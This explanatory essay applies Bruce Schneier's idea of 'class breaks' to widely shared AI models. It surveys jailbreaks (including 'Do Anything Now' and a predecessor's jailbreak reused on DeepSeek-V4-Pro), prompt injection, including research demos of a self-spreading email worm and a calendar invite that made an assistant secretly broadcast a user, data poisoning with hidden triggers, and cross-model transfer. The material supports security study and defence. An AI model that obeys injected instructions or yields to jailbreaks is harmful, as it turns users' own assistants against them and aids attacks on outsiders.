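# Bruce Schneier's "class breaks" and widely shared AI models

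## What is a class break, and what did Schneier argue?

A class break is a vulnerability that lets the same attack work on every system of a kind. The term comes from computer security. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, brought it to a wider public at the end of 2016, using hotel doors as his main example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a thief who opens one door may still fail at the next, even if the locks share a design. But if the design of an electronic lock has a flaw, someone can make a key card that opens every door. Schneier was thinking of locks, cars and webcams. Since then, many products have come to depend on a few shared AI models, and a flaw in one of those models might also be a class break.

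### The argument

Schneier wrote *Class Breaks* (2016) for Edge.org, a website that put one question a year to scientists and writers. That year it asked which scientific term or concept ought to be more widely known. Edge published the answer on 30 December 2016, and Schneier reposted it on a personal blog on 3 January 2017.

The argument starts with one skilled attacker who works out how to defeat the system. The attacker then writes software that can carry out the attack unattended. Because the software works over the internet, the attacker doesn't have to be near the victim. The attacker can also give the software to other people, who can use it without having the skill needed to create it. Each of these steps removes a limit on burglary, since burglars work slowly, have to be near their targets, and need a lock-picking skill that few people have.

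In *Click Here to Kill Everyone*, a longer article published the same month, Schneier explained what this means for defenders. A homeowner worries about burglars who live close enough to bother, but anyone running a computer network has to worry about the best attacker in the world, because that person makes the tool that all the others will use. His example was the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that many large websites relied on. Attackers who had hijacked huge numbers of webcams and digital video recorders knocked Twitter, Reddit and Netflix offline. Whoever found the underlying flaw released the attack code, and within a week a dozen attack tools were using it.

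Schneier does not set out formal conditions for a class break, but the argument rests on five:

1. Shared flaw: every system of the kind has the same weakness.
2. Cheap repetition: after the first success, each further one costs next to nothing.
3. Action at a distance: the attacker does not have to be where the target is.
4. Transferable skill: people who could never have found the flaw can still use it.
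5. Persistence until repair: the attack goes on working until someone fixes the flaw, and where each copy needs its own fix, it goes on working on every copy that has not had one.

The fifth gets only half a sentence in the essay, but it may matter most in practice. In *Patching Is Failing as a Security Paradigm*, a chapter of his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Schneier gives the industry's rule of thumb for how quickly people install patches, the updates that fix a flaw. A quarter of users install a patch the day it comes out, a quarter within a month, a quarter within a year, and a quarter never. By that estimate, half of all copies are still open to attack a month after the patch comes out, and a quarter remain so permanently.

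Flaws in hotel locks have had worse consequences than that. The book returns to class breaks, and Schneier's *Endnotes* to it cite press reports on the lock maker Onity. Burglars were using a flaw in its keycard locks for a string of hotel break-ins in November 2012, and were still using it in May 2013, months after the company's fix. Researchers later broke the VingCard lock, and its manufacturer estimated that between 500,000 and a million locks were vulnerable. In *Security Vulnerabilities in VingCard Electronic Locks*, Schneier called patching them "a nightmare" because someone has to update each lock's firmware individually.

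Readers of the blog objected that class breaks weren't peculiar to computers, and they had a point. Below the repost of *Class Breaks*, a commenter, PJ, noted that padlocks as a class can be broken with liquid nitrogen and a hammer. Another, WhiskersInMenlo, brought up master keys, where a person who learns the master pattern from one lock can open every lock in the building. PJ thought the new part was automation. With padlocks, someone has to go to each one and break it by hand.

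This suggests treating the five conditions as matters of degree. The padlock has the shared flaw, but repeating the attack on other padlocks takes too much effort. A master key makes repetition easy, but only within one building. The Onity burglars had to go to each door, so Schneier's leading example lacks action at a distance unless the locks are online, a case the essay adds separately. The recorders and webcams hijacked in 2016 met all five conditions. Many of them could not be patched, and the only fix for the recorders was to replace them.

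### Burglaries and floods

Schneier grants that risk managers already know the pattern. Burglaries and house fires happen to different homes in a neighbourhood at different times of the year, while a flood or an earthquake affects everyone in the neighbourhood or no one. Insurers can handle both kinds of risk, but Schneier argues that computers are moving more and more of life from the first kind to the second.

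Some arithmetic shows how different they are. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The average is 10 failures a year whether the systems fail separately or all together, but the spread around that average depends on how correlated the failures are. If *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number of failures is *n·p*·(1 − *p*)·[1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ]. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the variance.

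| Correlation between any two systems | Standard deviation, 1,000 systems (average 10 failures) | Standard deviation, 1,000,000 systems (average 10,000 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | about 3 | about 99 |
| 0.01 | about 10 | about 9,950 |
| 1 (all fail together) | about 99 | about 99,500 |

If failures are independent, a firm with enough staff and spares for 20 repairs a year will run short less than once in 500 years. If all the systems fail together, the same firm has no failures in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other year. No year has the average of 10 failures, which is the figure most planning starts from, and capacity for 20 repairs is nearly useless. The firm has to either prepare to lose every system at once or knowingly accept that risk.

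The middle row is perhaps the more surprising. A correlation of 0.01 between any two systems would be hard to notice by looking at a few of them, yet it triples the spread among 1,000 systems and makes the spread among a million about as large as the average. Insurers normally rely on large pools to smooth out bad luck. When risks are independent, growing the pool from a thousand to a million cuts the spread from about a third of the average to 1% of it, but shared causes take that benefit away.

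In an interview with the security news site SecureWorld (2019), Schneier made the same point using repair shops as an example. Cars break down at different times, and garages have developed to handle a steady stream of them, but no repair trade exists that could fix everyone's refrigerator on the same day.

Schneier acknowledges that the comparison with floods is imperfect, because floods are random, whereas attackers look for class breaks and keep using each one they find until someone repairs it. This undermines the 1% figure in the calculation above. The chance of a flood does not depend on how many houses stand on the plain, but the reward for breaking a system grows with the number of copies in use, and so, presumably, does the effort that attackers put into it. Attackers also choose when to strike, so years without an attack are weaker evidence of safety than years without a flood.

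### Two recommendations

Schneier drew two pieces of advice from this. Society should give more weight to the precautionary principle, which the essay describes as holding back a new technology that could do very great harm until there are "proofs of security". Engineers should assume class breaks will happen and build systems that stay secure despite them. Schneier thought the resulting world would be "differently secure" rather than less secure. For example, driverless cars would be much safer than cars with human drivers until a class break suddenly ended that advantage.

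The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with what Schneier wrote soon after. In the chapter on patching, he concedes that engineers lack the skill to get security right the first time and so have "no choice but to patch quickly". Given that limitation, few products could meet a demand for proof. One reader, Nick P, thought this too gloomy and listed techniques, some dating from the 1960s, that provably rule out whole classes of error. He attributed the neglect of these techniques to apathy.

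The essay gives no method for the second recommendation. A reader named Jonathan Barnes offered a modest example, a networked door lock whose owner can switch off the electronics and use an ordinary key until a fix arrives. The flaw remains in every lock, but attackers can't use it to open locks whose electronics are off.

### The monoculture debate

The worry behind the essay was much older than 2016. In September 2003, Schneier and six other security specialists wrote *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft's dominance. Its publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a trade group that had already warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft. The specialists cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They called the result a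 monoculture, meaning a population of systems so alike that they share the same weaknesses.

Their main concern was "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads by itself from machine to machine. Two recent worms, Nimda and Slammer, had spread this way through Windows computers. Geer and colleagues explained that the worms needed little guesswork about their next target because nearly all targets had the same flaws. They also pointed out that redundancy, meaning spare copies of a system, protects against random faults but does little against a shared flaw, because the attack that takes down the original takes down the spares too. The same is true of any class break. Only diversity helps against a shared flaw, so they proposed that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job at the consulting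 company @Stake over the report, as eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) recounted.

Schneier's 2017 version is broader because it no longer requires the attack to spread by itself. A key card that opens every door is a class break, even though the attack doesn't spread from one lock to another.

By 2010 Schneier was less convinced that software diversity was the remedy. He revisited the debate with Marcus Ranum, a security expert who had attacked the 2003 report when it appeared. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) found three flaws in the old argument. First, computers that run the same software still differ in their firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches, which is why the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. (Microsoft's Scott Charney had said much the same to Geer in 2004, according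 to *Monoculture Debate*, an account from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.) Second, diversity is expensive, and experts who lock down one system may do better than less expert staff who look after two. Third, two operating systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and a network that uses both can be attacked through either. Schneier still called monoculture dangerous, but thought it more important to protect the systems already in use.

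The Storm figures are good evidence that a shared product does not mean a correlation of 1. The third point is weaker. Two commenters on the blog version, *Software Monoculture*, Loic Nageleisen and kangaroo, replied that one farmer may sensibly grow one kind of potato, but that it is dangerous for a whole country to do so. The earlier calculation supports them. If the 1,000 systems are split into two halves of different design, each with an independent 1% chance of failing as a block, the average number of failures is still 10. The chance that something fails roughly doubles, to just under 2%, which is Schneier's complaint, but the chance of losing all 1,000 drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. A single company that needs both halves to work is worse off. But the 50% cap was meant to protect society, and a society that can get by on one half is far better off.

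Ten years later, Schneier argued for variety again. In July 2020 an intruder took over Twitter's internal systems and posted from the accounts of Joe Biden, Bill Gates and others. In *On the Twitter Hack* (2020), Schneier called this a class break and wrote that users could have done nothing to stop it, and that it would have mattered much less if there had been 100 companies like Twitter. This use stretched the term. In 2017 a reader, Jason Garman, had described an attacker who breaks into a lock maker's central servers and opens every internet-connected lock of that brand. The outcome for the people who rely on the locks is the same as in a class break, but Garman said this was not one by the strict definition, because the attacker breaks into one system once and doesn't repeat the attack.

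### Foundation models

Both patterns, many identical copies and one central service, occur in AI. A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains once and people then use in many products, with or without adapting it. Each product, customer or installation that runs the model is a deployment. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet, so the provider can change it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Once people have their own copies, the developer can't change or recall them.

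## Which flaws in a shared AI model count as class breaks?

Three of Schneier's essays on attacks against large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, were written from 2024 to 2026 and never use the term "class break". *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) comes closest, saying that there is no way to block one family of attacks "as a class". "Class" there refers to a group of attacks, whereas a class break defeats a class of systems.

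Others have made much the same argument about AI using the engineering term "single point of failure", which means a part whose failure brings down everything that depends on it. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They warned that products adapted from such a model inherit its defects, and that the model is a single point of failure for all of them. Their warning was largely a forecast, since it came more than a year before ChatGPT. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which about 100 experts prepared for governments, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure.

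The newer term is broader than Schneier's "class break". For example, if a provider's computers go down, every product that relies on them stops working, but nobody has an attack to repeat. A class break requires a flaw that someone can exploit repeatedly, and some flaws in AI models fit that description better than others.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It easily meets most of Schneier's conditions because every deployment of the model has the same weakness, the attacker can be anywhere, and other people can copy the method. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared the most useful jailbreaks to recipes because whoever has one can keep getting accurate, harmful information out of the model. Adam Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure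 Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers can't safely publish a powerful jailbreak because others could use it before the developer fixes it.

But the victims are different. A hotel burglar breaks into someone else's room, while someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually working in their own account and doesn't affect anyone else's conversations. The people harmed are outsiders, such as a company that the attacker then attacks with malware the model helped to write. One jailbreak "affects all users" of a model only in the sense that anyone who learns the method can use it.

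The number of copies matters less for a jailbreak than for a flaw in a lock. A flaw in a million locks is worse than the same flaw in a thousand because more rooms can be robbed, but an attacker who wants malware needs only one deployment that will produce it. The harm from a jailbreak grows with the number of people who know it and with what the model can do for them.

This also weakens the case for diversity, which Geer and colleagues proposed as the remedy for monoculture. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a second design makes total failure much less likely but some failure more likely. An attacker who wants a jailbreak needs only one model to fail, and can choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this point in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which launched a ranking of four leading models. It estimated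 what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models and estimated that one would cost over $14,000, if it exists. For a task that all four models can do, an attacker need only spend the $58, so strong safeguards on the other models help only with tasks that the weakest one can't do.

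Some jailbreaks hurt the deployment's owner. Schneier mentions a car dealership whose chatbot a customer tricked into selling a car for $1. He classes this as prompt injection, but as the terms are used here it is closer to a jailbreak, because nobody had hidden instructions in anything the chatbot was reading for someone else. A trick like that could work on every dealership whose chatbot is built on the same model, and each would bear its own loss, as hotels do.

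### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. This is the closest match to the hotel locks, because an attacker can write one message and send it to a million people whose email assistants run on the same model. Any data or money lost belongs to the recipients, who have done nothing wrong.

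Schneier explains the weakness using the telephone network. In the 1960s, playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone let the caller make free calls, and a hacker named John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. Anyone who knew the trick could use it on any such phone, so it was a class break decades before the term became well known. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but none of this fixed the problem, because the commands to the switching equipment travelled on the same channel as the callers' voices. A new standard, Signaling System 7, fixed it by putting the commands on a separate channel, and spread through the network in the 1980s.

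Language models have the same weakness. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an incoming email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text it processes. Nothing in the design marks some tokens as commands and others as information. Schneier thinks engineers can't simply copy the telephone companies' solution, because people want a model to change its behavior in response to what it reads.

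Prompt injection is less certain to be unsolvable than Schneier sometimes suggests. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which he wrote with Barath Raghavan in January 2026, calls it "an unsolvable problem" that gets worse when models have tools and act independently. But they also say that nobody knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them. It is more certain that developers can block particular injections but have no general safeguard for today's models.

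Injections can also spread by themselves, which is what worried Geer and colleagues about Windows. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), Schneier, Oleg Brodt, Elad Feldman and Ben Nassi describe an experiment in which a hostile email made an assistant copy the instructions into new messages that it drafted for its owner. Once sent, those messages infected the recipients' assistants too. The original email also stayed in the victim's archive, where the assistant could come across it again. In a second experiment, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to start a video call and secretly broadcast a user who had only asked about upcoming meetings. Both were research demonstrations, and the email worm spread slowly, with "sublinear" growth.

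Injections work less uniformly than a key card flaw, because the hostile text has to reach an assistant that will read it, and the damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only summarise web pages can do little damage, while one that can send email and make payments can do a lot. Brodt and the others assume that some hostile text will get in, so they recommend restricting what an agent may do afterwards. This is close to Schneier's 2017 advice to design systems that stay secure despite class breaks, but more concrete.

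### Flaws from training

A flaw can also enter a model before anyone deploys it. Developers train models on text that comes largely from sources such as the open internet, where an attacker can plant documents in the hope that they end up in the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give each size a hidden trigger, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Large models would be much harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, as had seemed natural to assume. However, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and even the largest was small compared with the leading commercial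 models.

A planted flaw is like a secret master key that an employee of the lock maker builds into the design. The attacker does the hard work once, while the model is being made, and every product built on the model may have the flaw from its first day, though customers who train the model further could weaken the flaw without knowing it was there. The flaw also needn't meet the condition of transferable skill, because the person who planted it might tell nobody what the trigger is. That limits the number of attackers, but it also makes defenders less likely to discover the flaw.

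Other flaws arise without anyone planting them. A model might learn to make the same security mistake whenever programmers ask it for a certain piece of code. At first this resembles Schneier's flood, because many products have the same defect and their failures are correlated, but no one is causing them on purpose. It becomes a class break once an attacker notices the mistake and starts looking for it in other companies' software. The broken systems are the programs the model wrote, which keep running even if the model is fixed or withdrawn.

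### How insurers have responded

Prompt injection and flaws from training could cause losses for many customers of one model at once. Insurers had begun to worry about this by November 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company whose AI agent had gone wrong, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

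Insurers can price a very large loss if similar losses happen independently, but pooling many customers helps little when their losses are correlated. Excluding correlated losses from coverage leaves the risk with the customers, who are usually less able to bear it, and does not reduce the correlation.

### How often an attack has to work

A card that exploits a flaw in a lock should open the door every time. Attacks on AI models are less reliable, partly because a model's answers vary at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to break the safeguards of AI models, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its challenge of 16 to 27 November 2026, 2.8% of the 5.7 million attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra,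 to 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Attackers can keep trying even if each attempt has only a 0.3% chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 3% | 26% | 95% |
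| 2.8% (whole challenge) | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

On a separate Gray Swan benchmark for chemical weapons, 1.4% of attacks on GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, succeeded. At that rate, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which Gray Swan's totals suggest is false. The 4,508 participants made on average more than 1,200 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did, about a quarter of the total. Some of the others probably gave up after a handful of tries, but skill must account for part of the gap, since those who succeeded averaged 133 successes each. This is roughly what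 one would expect if a few people find a method that works and reuse it, although the totals don't show how many successes came from the same method.

If so, the rates combine the difficulty of finding a jailbreak with the difficulty of using one, and only the second matters to people who get the method from someone else. Davies (2025) reported that his team had broken every frontier system it had tested, but that the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. But if others can copy the jailbreak, only the person who finds it has to spend those seven hours.

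A prompt injection can harm many people even if it rarely works. The attacker may get only one chance with each victim, and may never learn whether it worked, but can send the same text to any number of people. If an injection works on 1% of a million assistants, there are 10,000 victims. Because those assistants share a model, their failures may not be independent, so a given text might work on nearly all of them or on hardly any.

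### How much a jailbreak unlocks

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth, or how many kinds of forbidden task each one unlocks on a model. Key cards don't vary in this way because they only open doors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, even on unrelated subjects. CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", which circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch and worked for almost any forbidden question. The narrowest jailbreaks may get only one bad answer to one question.

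In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which rates jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic released the draft when it returned its model Claude Fable 5 to service after a suspension, and that it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes, most of which have some counterpart in Schneier's argument.

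| Axis | What it measures | Nearest condition for a class break |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | Cheap repetition, in part |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack | Cheap repetition and transferable skill |
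| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Transferable skill |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Raters may raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that no fix is likely soon, which corresponds to Schneier's condition of persistence. Another is that the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. Even a narrow or unreliable jailbreak can then get a high rating, because what it produces may be an ordinary class break in millions of other systems.

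If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is at level 0, however broad or easy to use it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0 because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

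This makes sense as a measure of the additional harm from one jailbreak, but it means that a jailbreak can fall from a high level to 0 without anyone fixing it, just because other tools have caught up. Those tools may include rival AI models. If several models of similar ability all have weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one adds little to what attackers can already do. Each jailbreak could therefore get a low rating while the danger from all of them together remains high.

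By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard score for the severity of software flaws. It grades them by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's axes.

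None of Anthropic's four axes measures how many products run the model or how many other models the same method would break. Leaving out the number of products is reasonable for misuse by a model's own users, who need only one deployment. It would be a serious gap in a scale for prompt injection, where every additional deployment is another possible victim. By contrast, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty programme 0DIN, treats the number of models and vendors that a method affects as a main part of its severity.

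## Does a break in one model work on others?

A class break in a hotel lock affects every lock of the same make, but a jailbreak could affect a single model, that model and its successors, every model trained on its outputs, or most of the industry's models. How many it affects depends on transfer, meaning whether an attack made for one model also works on others.

Researchers call an attack "universal" either because it works on many harmful requests or because it works on many models, so breadth is easy to confuse with transfer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons, on one model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues,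 2026) uses the word for an attack aimed at many models at once. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023) names the two properties separately in its title, and showed that attacks could transfer between language models with safety training.

### How many attacks does it take?

Reported transfer rates vary a lot. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, gives an average of about 43% for the most transferable attack it covers. In *JailBound*'s (2026) tests, attacks developed on one open-weight Qwen model transferred well to several open-weight models from other families but succeeded only 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a hosted model.

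Averages like these don't show how large the class is. If each of two attacks breaks half the models, together they might break every model, or they might both break the same half. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore measure systemic adversarial robustness, which is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool. A low score means that a few attacks are enough to break that share.

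Suppose an attacker can break each of the four models in a pool. The score still depends on which attacks work on more than one model.

| What the available attacks break | Attacks needed for all four (score) | Attacks needed for three of the four (score) |
|---|---|---|
| One attack breaks A, B, C and D | 1 (0.25) | 1 (0.25) |
| One breaks A, B and C; another breaks D | 2 (0.5) | 1 (0.25) |
| One breaks A and B; another breaks C and D | 2 (0.5) | 2 (0.5) |
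| Four attacks break one model each | 4 (1) | 3 (0.75) |

The pool in the first row is open to a class break, because one attack works on every model in it. In the last row, each model is its own class, so a break in one doesn't work on the others. Testing each model separately would give all four pools the same rating, since every model in them can be broken.

Nobody can check every possible attack on real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate how many attacks it takes to break a given share of a pool. They search for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest until they have broken enough of the pool. They first tried this on pools of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. When all 20 learned from the labels of one shared "teacher" program, an attacker needed clearly fewer attacks to break 85% of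 them, although each program was about as hard to break on its own as it was without the shared teacher.

The next experiments covered language models and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. One pool had six models, five from the Qwen family and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both pools were trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on outputs attributed to Claude Opus. The table gives the number of attacks needed to break every model in the pool, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

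| Stage | Six models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus outputs | 1.73 | 3.82 |

The teacher that did most of the damage was DeepSeek-R1 in the pool of eight models and Claude Opus in the pool of six. Even before distillation, some models in each pool were already a class, because one attack could break more than one of them. An attacker needed on average only 1.2 attacks to break half of the models in the pool of six, and 2.0 in the pool of eight.

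The count may fall because each model has become easier to break, even if the models share no more weaknesses than before. The method also treats a model as broken if it answers a harmful request without a jailbreak, so training that weakens a model's refusals lowers the count too. To address this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeatedly tested ten small models during training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. The score for breaking 85% of the pool began to fall earlier than the models' average individual robustness and fell further, by 15.0% compared with 5.3%.

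That supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it. When the search can't break enough of the pool, the request gets the worst-case score of 1. If a model that was hard to break then becomes slightly easier to break, the pool's score can drop sharply even if the models are no more alike than before. The digit experiment is less affected by this problem, but its programs are far simpler than a language model. Testing a pool in which each model learned from a different teacher would show how much of the drop comes from sharing a teacher.

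The attacker in these experiments also has full access to the models' parameters, which is realistic for open-weight models but not for hosted ones. The six models in the first pool started out as base models with no safety training, so the figure of 3.26 is weak evidence about safeguards. Each estimate is also an upper limit, because a better search might find one attack that could replace three. If *k* is the true minimum, *τ* the number of models to break, and *α* the share of the best possible result that each search achieves, the estimate can be as high as *k*·(1 + ln *τ*/*α*). For eight models and a perfect search, that is about three times the true minimum, and nobody can observe *α* for a real attack. The trends are more trustworthy than the figures, since other attack methods produced the same trends.

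Distillation might also make hosted models easier to attack. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025) reports that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar internal representations, and that distilling a teacher model into a student increases both the similarity and the transfer. This happened even when the training data contained none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests. Attackers could therefore use an openly available student to gain some of the access to its teacher that the teacher's developer withholds.

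### Successors and competitors

Developers usually build a new model with much the same methods as the last one, so an old jailbreak may still work. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked every time, without changes, in every field they tested. The whole process took about 15 minutes. This is close to Schneier's key card example, because the attacker needed no skill and the class of vulnerable systems extended beyond the original model.

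Transfer between successive models isn't always so complete. Timm and colleagues found ten jailbreaks that were universal for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, though Grok 4.5 was at least as weak as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields. Resistance can also carry over. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 resisted all of the testers' attacks, as did the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

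The best-known claim that a jailbreak affected most of the industry came in April 2025 from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notices about software flaws. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) listed eight services affected by one jailbreak and seven affected by another, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The centre said that each jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on all the services it affected, and took this as evidence of a "systemic weakness".

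The notice included a reply from only one company, DeepSeek, which called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the model's architecture. The notice's text lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks, but the company's own entry is marked "Not Affected" for the first and "Unknown" for the second. The other companies' entries are all marked "Unknown".

DeepSeek's distinction makes sense to an engineer deciding what to fix, but a trick that gets past eight companies' safeguards affects the same class of systems whether the cause is their shared architecture or similar safety training. The notice is weaker evidence of how reliable the jailbreaks were. It gives no success rates, and the centre rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own.

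FAR.AI's July 2026 tests are better evidence because the testers tried the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. They assembled 1,000 of these at random from 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, and an experienced tester chose the other 500 combinations. The table shows how many were universal, in FAR.AI's sense, in at least one of five fields.

| Model | Of 1,000 random attacks | Of 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
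|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

At least 116 of the 500 expert-chosen attacks must have been universal on both weak models, though not necessarily in the same field, because 385 were universal on one and 231 on the other. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal on either of the strong models. For attacks like these, the class of vulnerable models extended beyond one company but did not cover the whole industry.

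The difference seems to come from the defenses developers put around their models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the best results to more than a year of investment in layered defenses, and states that every weakness the testers found belongs to a known type of attack for which defenses exist. An attack that works on one model could therefore fail on an internally similar one that has a filter to catch it. *JailBound* lists filtering by the provider as one of several possible explanations for the low transfer rate to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

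The answer also depends on what counts as "the same attack". Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones. In their view, the underlying mechanism is what transfers. More models fall to a shared mechanism than to one fixed text, but someone has to do some work for each new target, so Schneier's condition of transferable skill is less fully met. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an exception, since the old text still worked on it.

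The two strong models could still be broken. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which they consider more effective against the best-defended targets. Davies had also reported breaking every frontier system his team tested. Robustness still varied between models in November 2026, when 5.7% of attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Neon on Gray Swan's benchmarks, compared with 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the rates were 6.2% and 2.9%. These rates don't show whether the attacks that broke one model would also have broken the other.

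### The same mistakes without an attacker

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even across companies.

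Accurate models often agree because they are often right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for that in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their score is essentially (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if they erred independently. A score of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict. On questions with four options, two models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to agree on about 81% of answers. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is about 0.5. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

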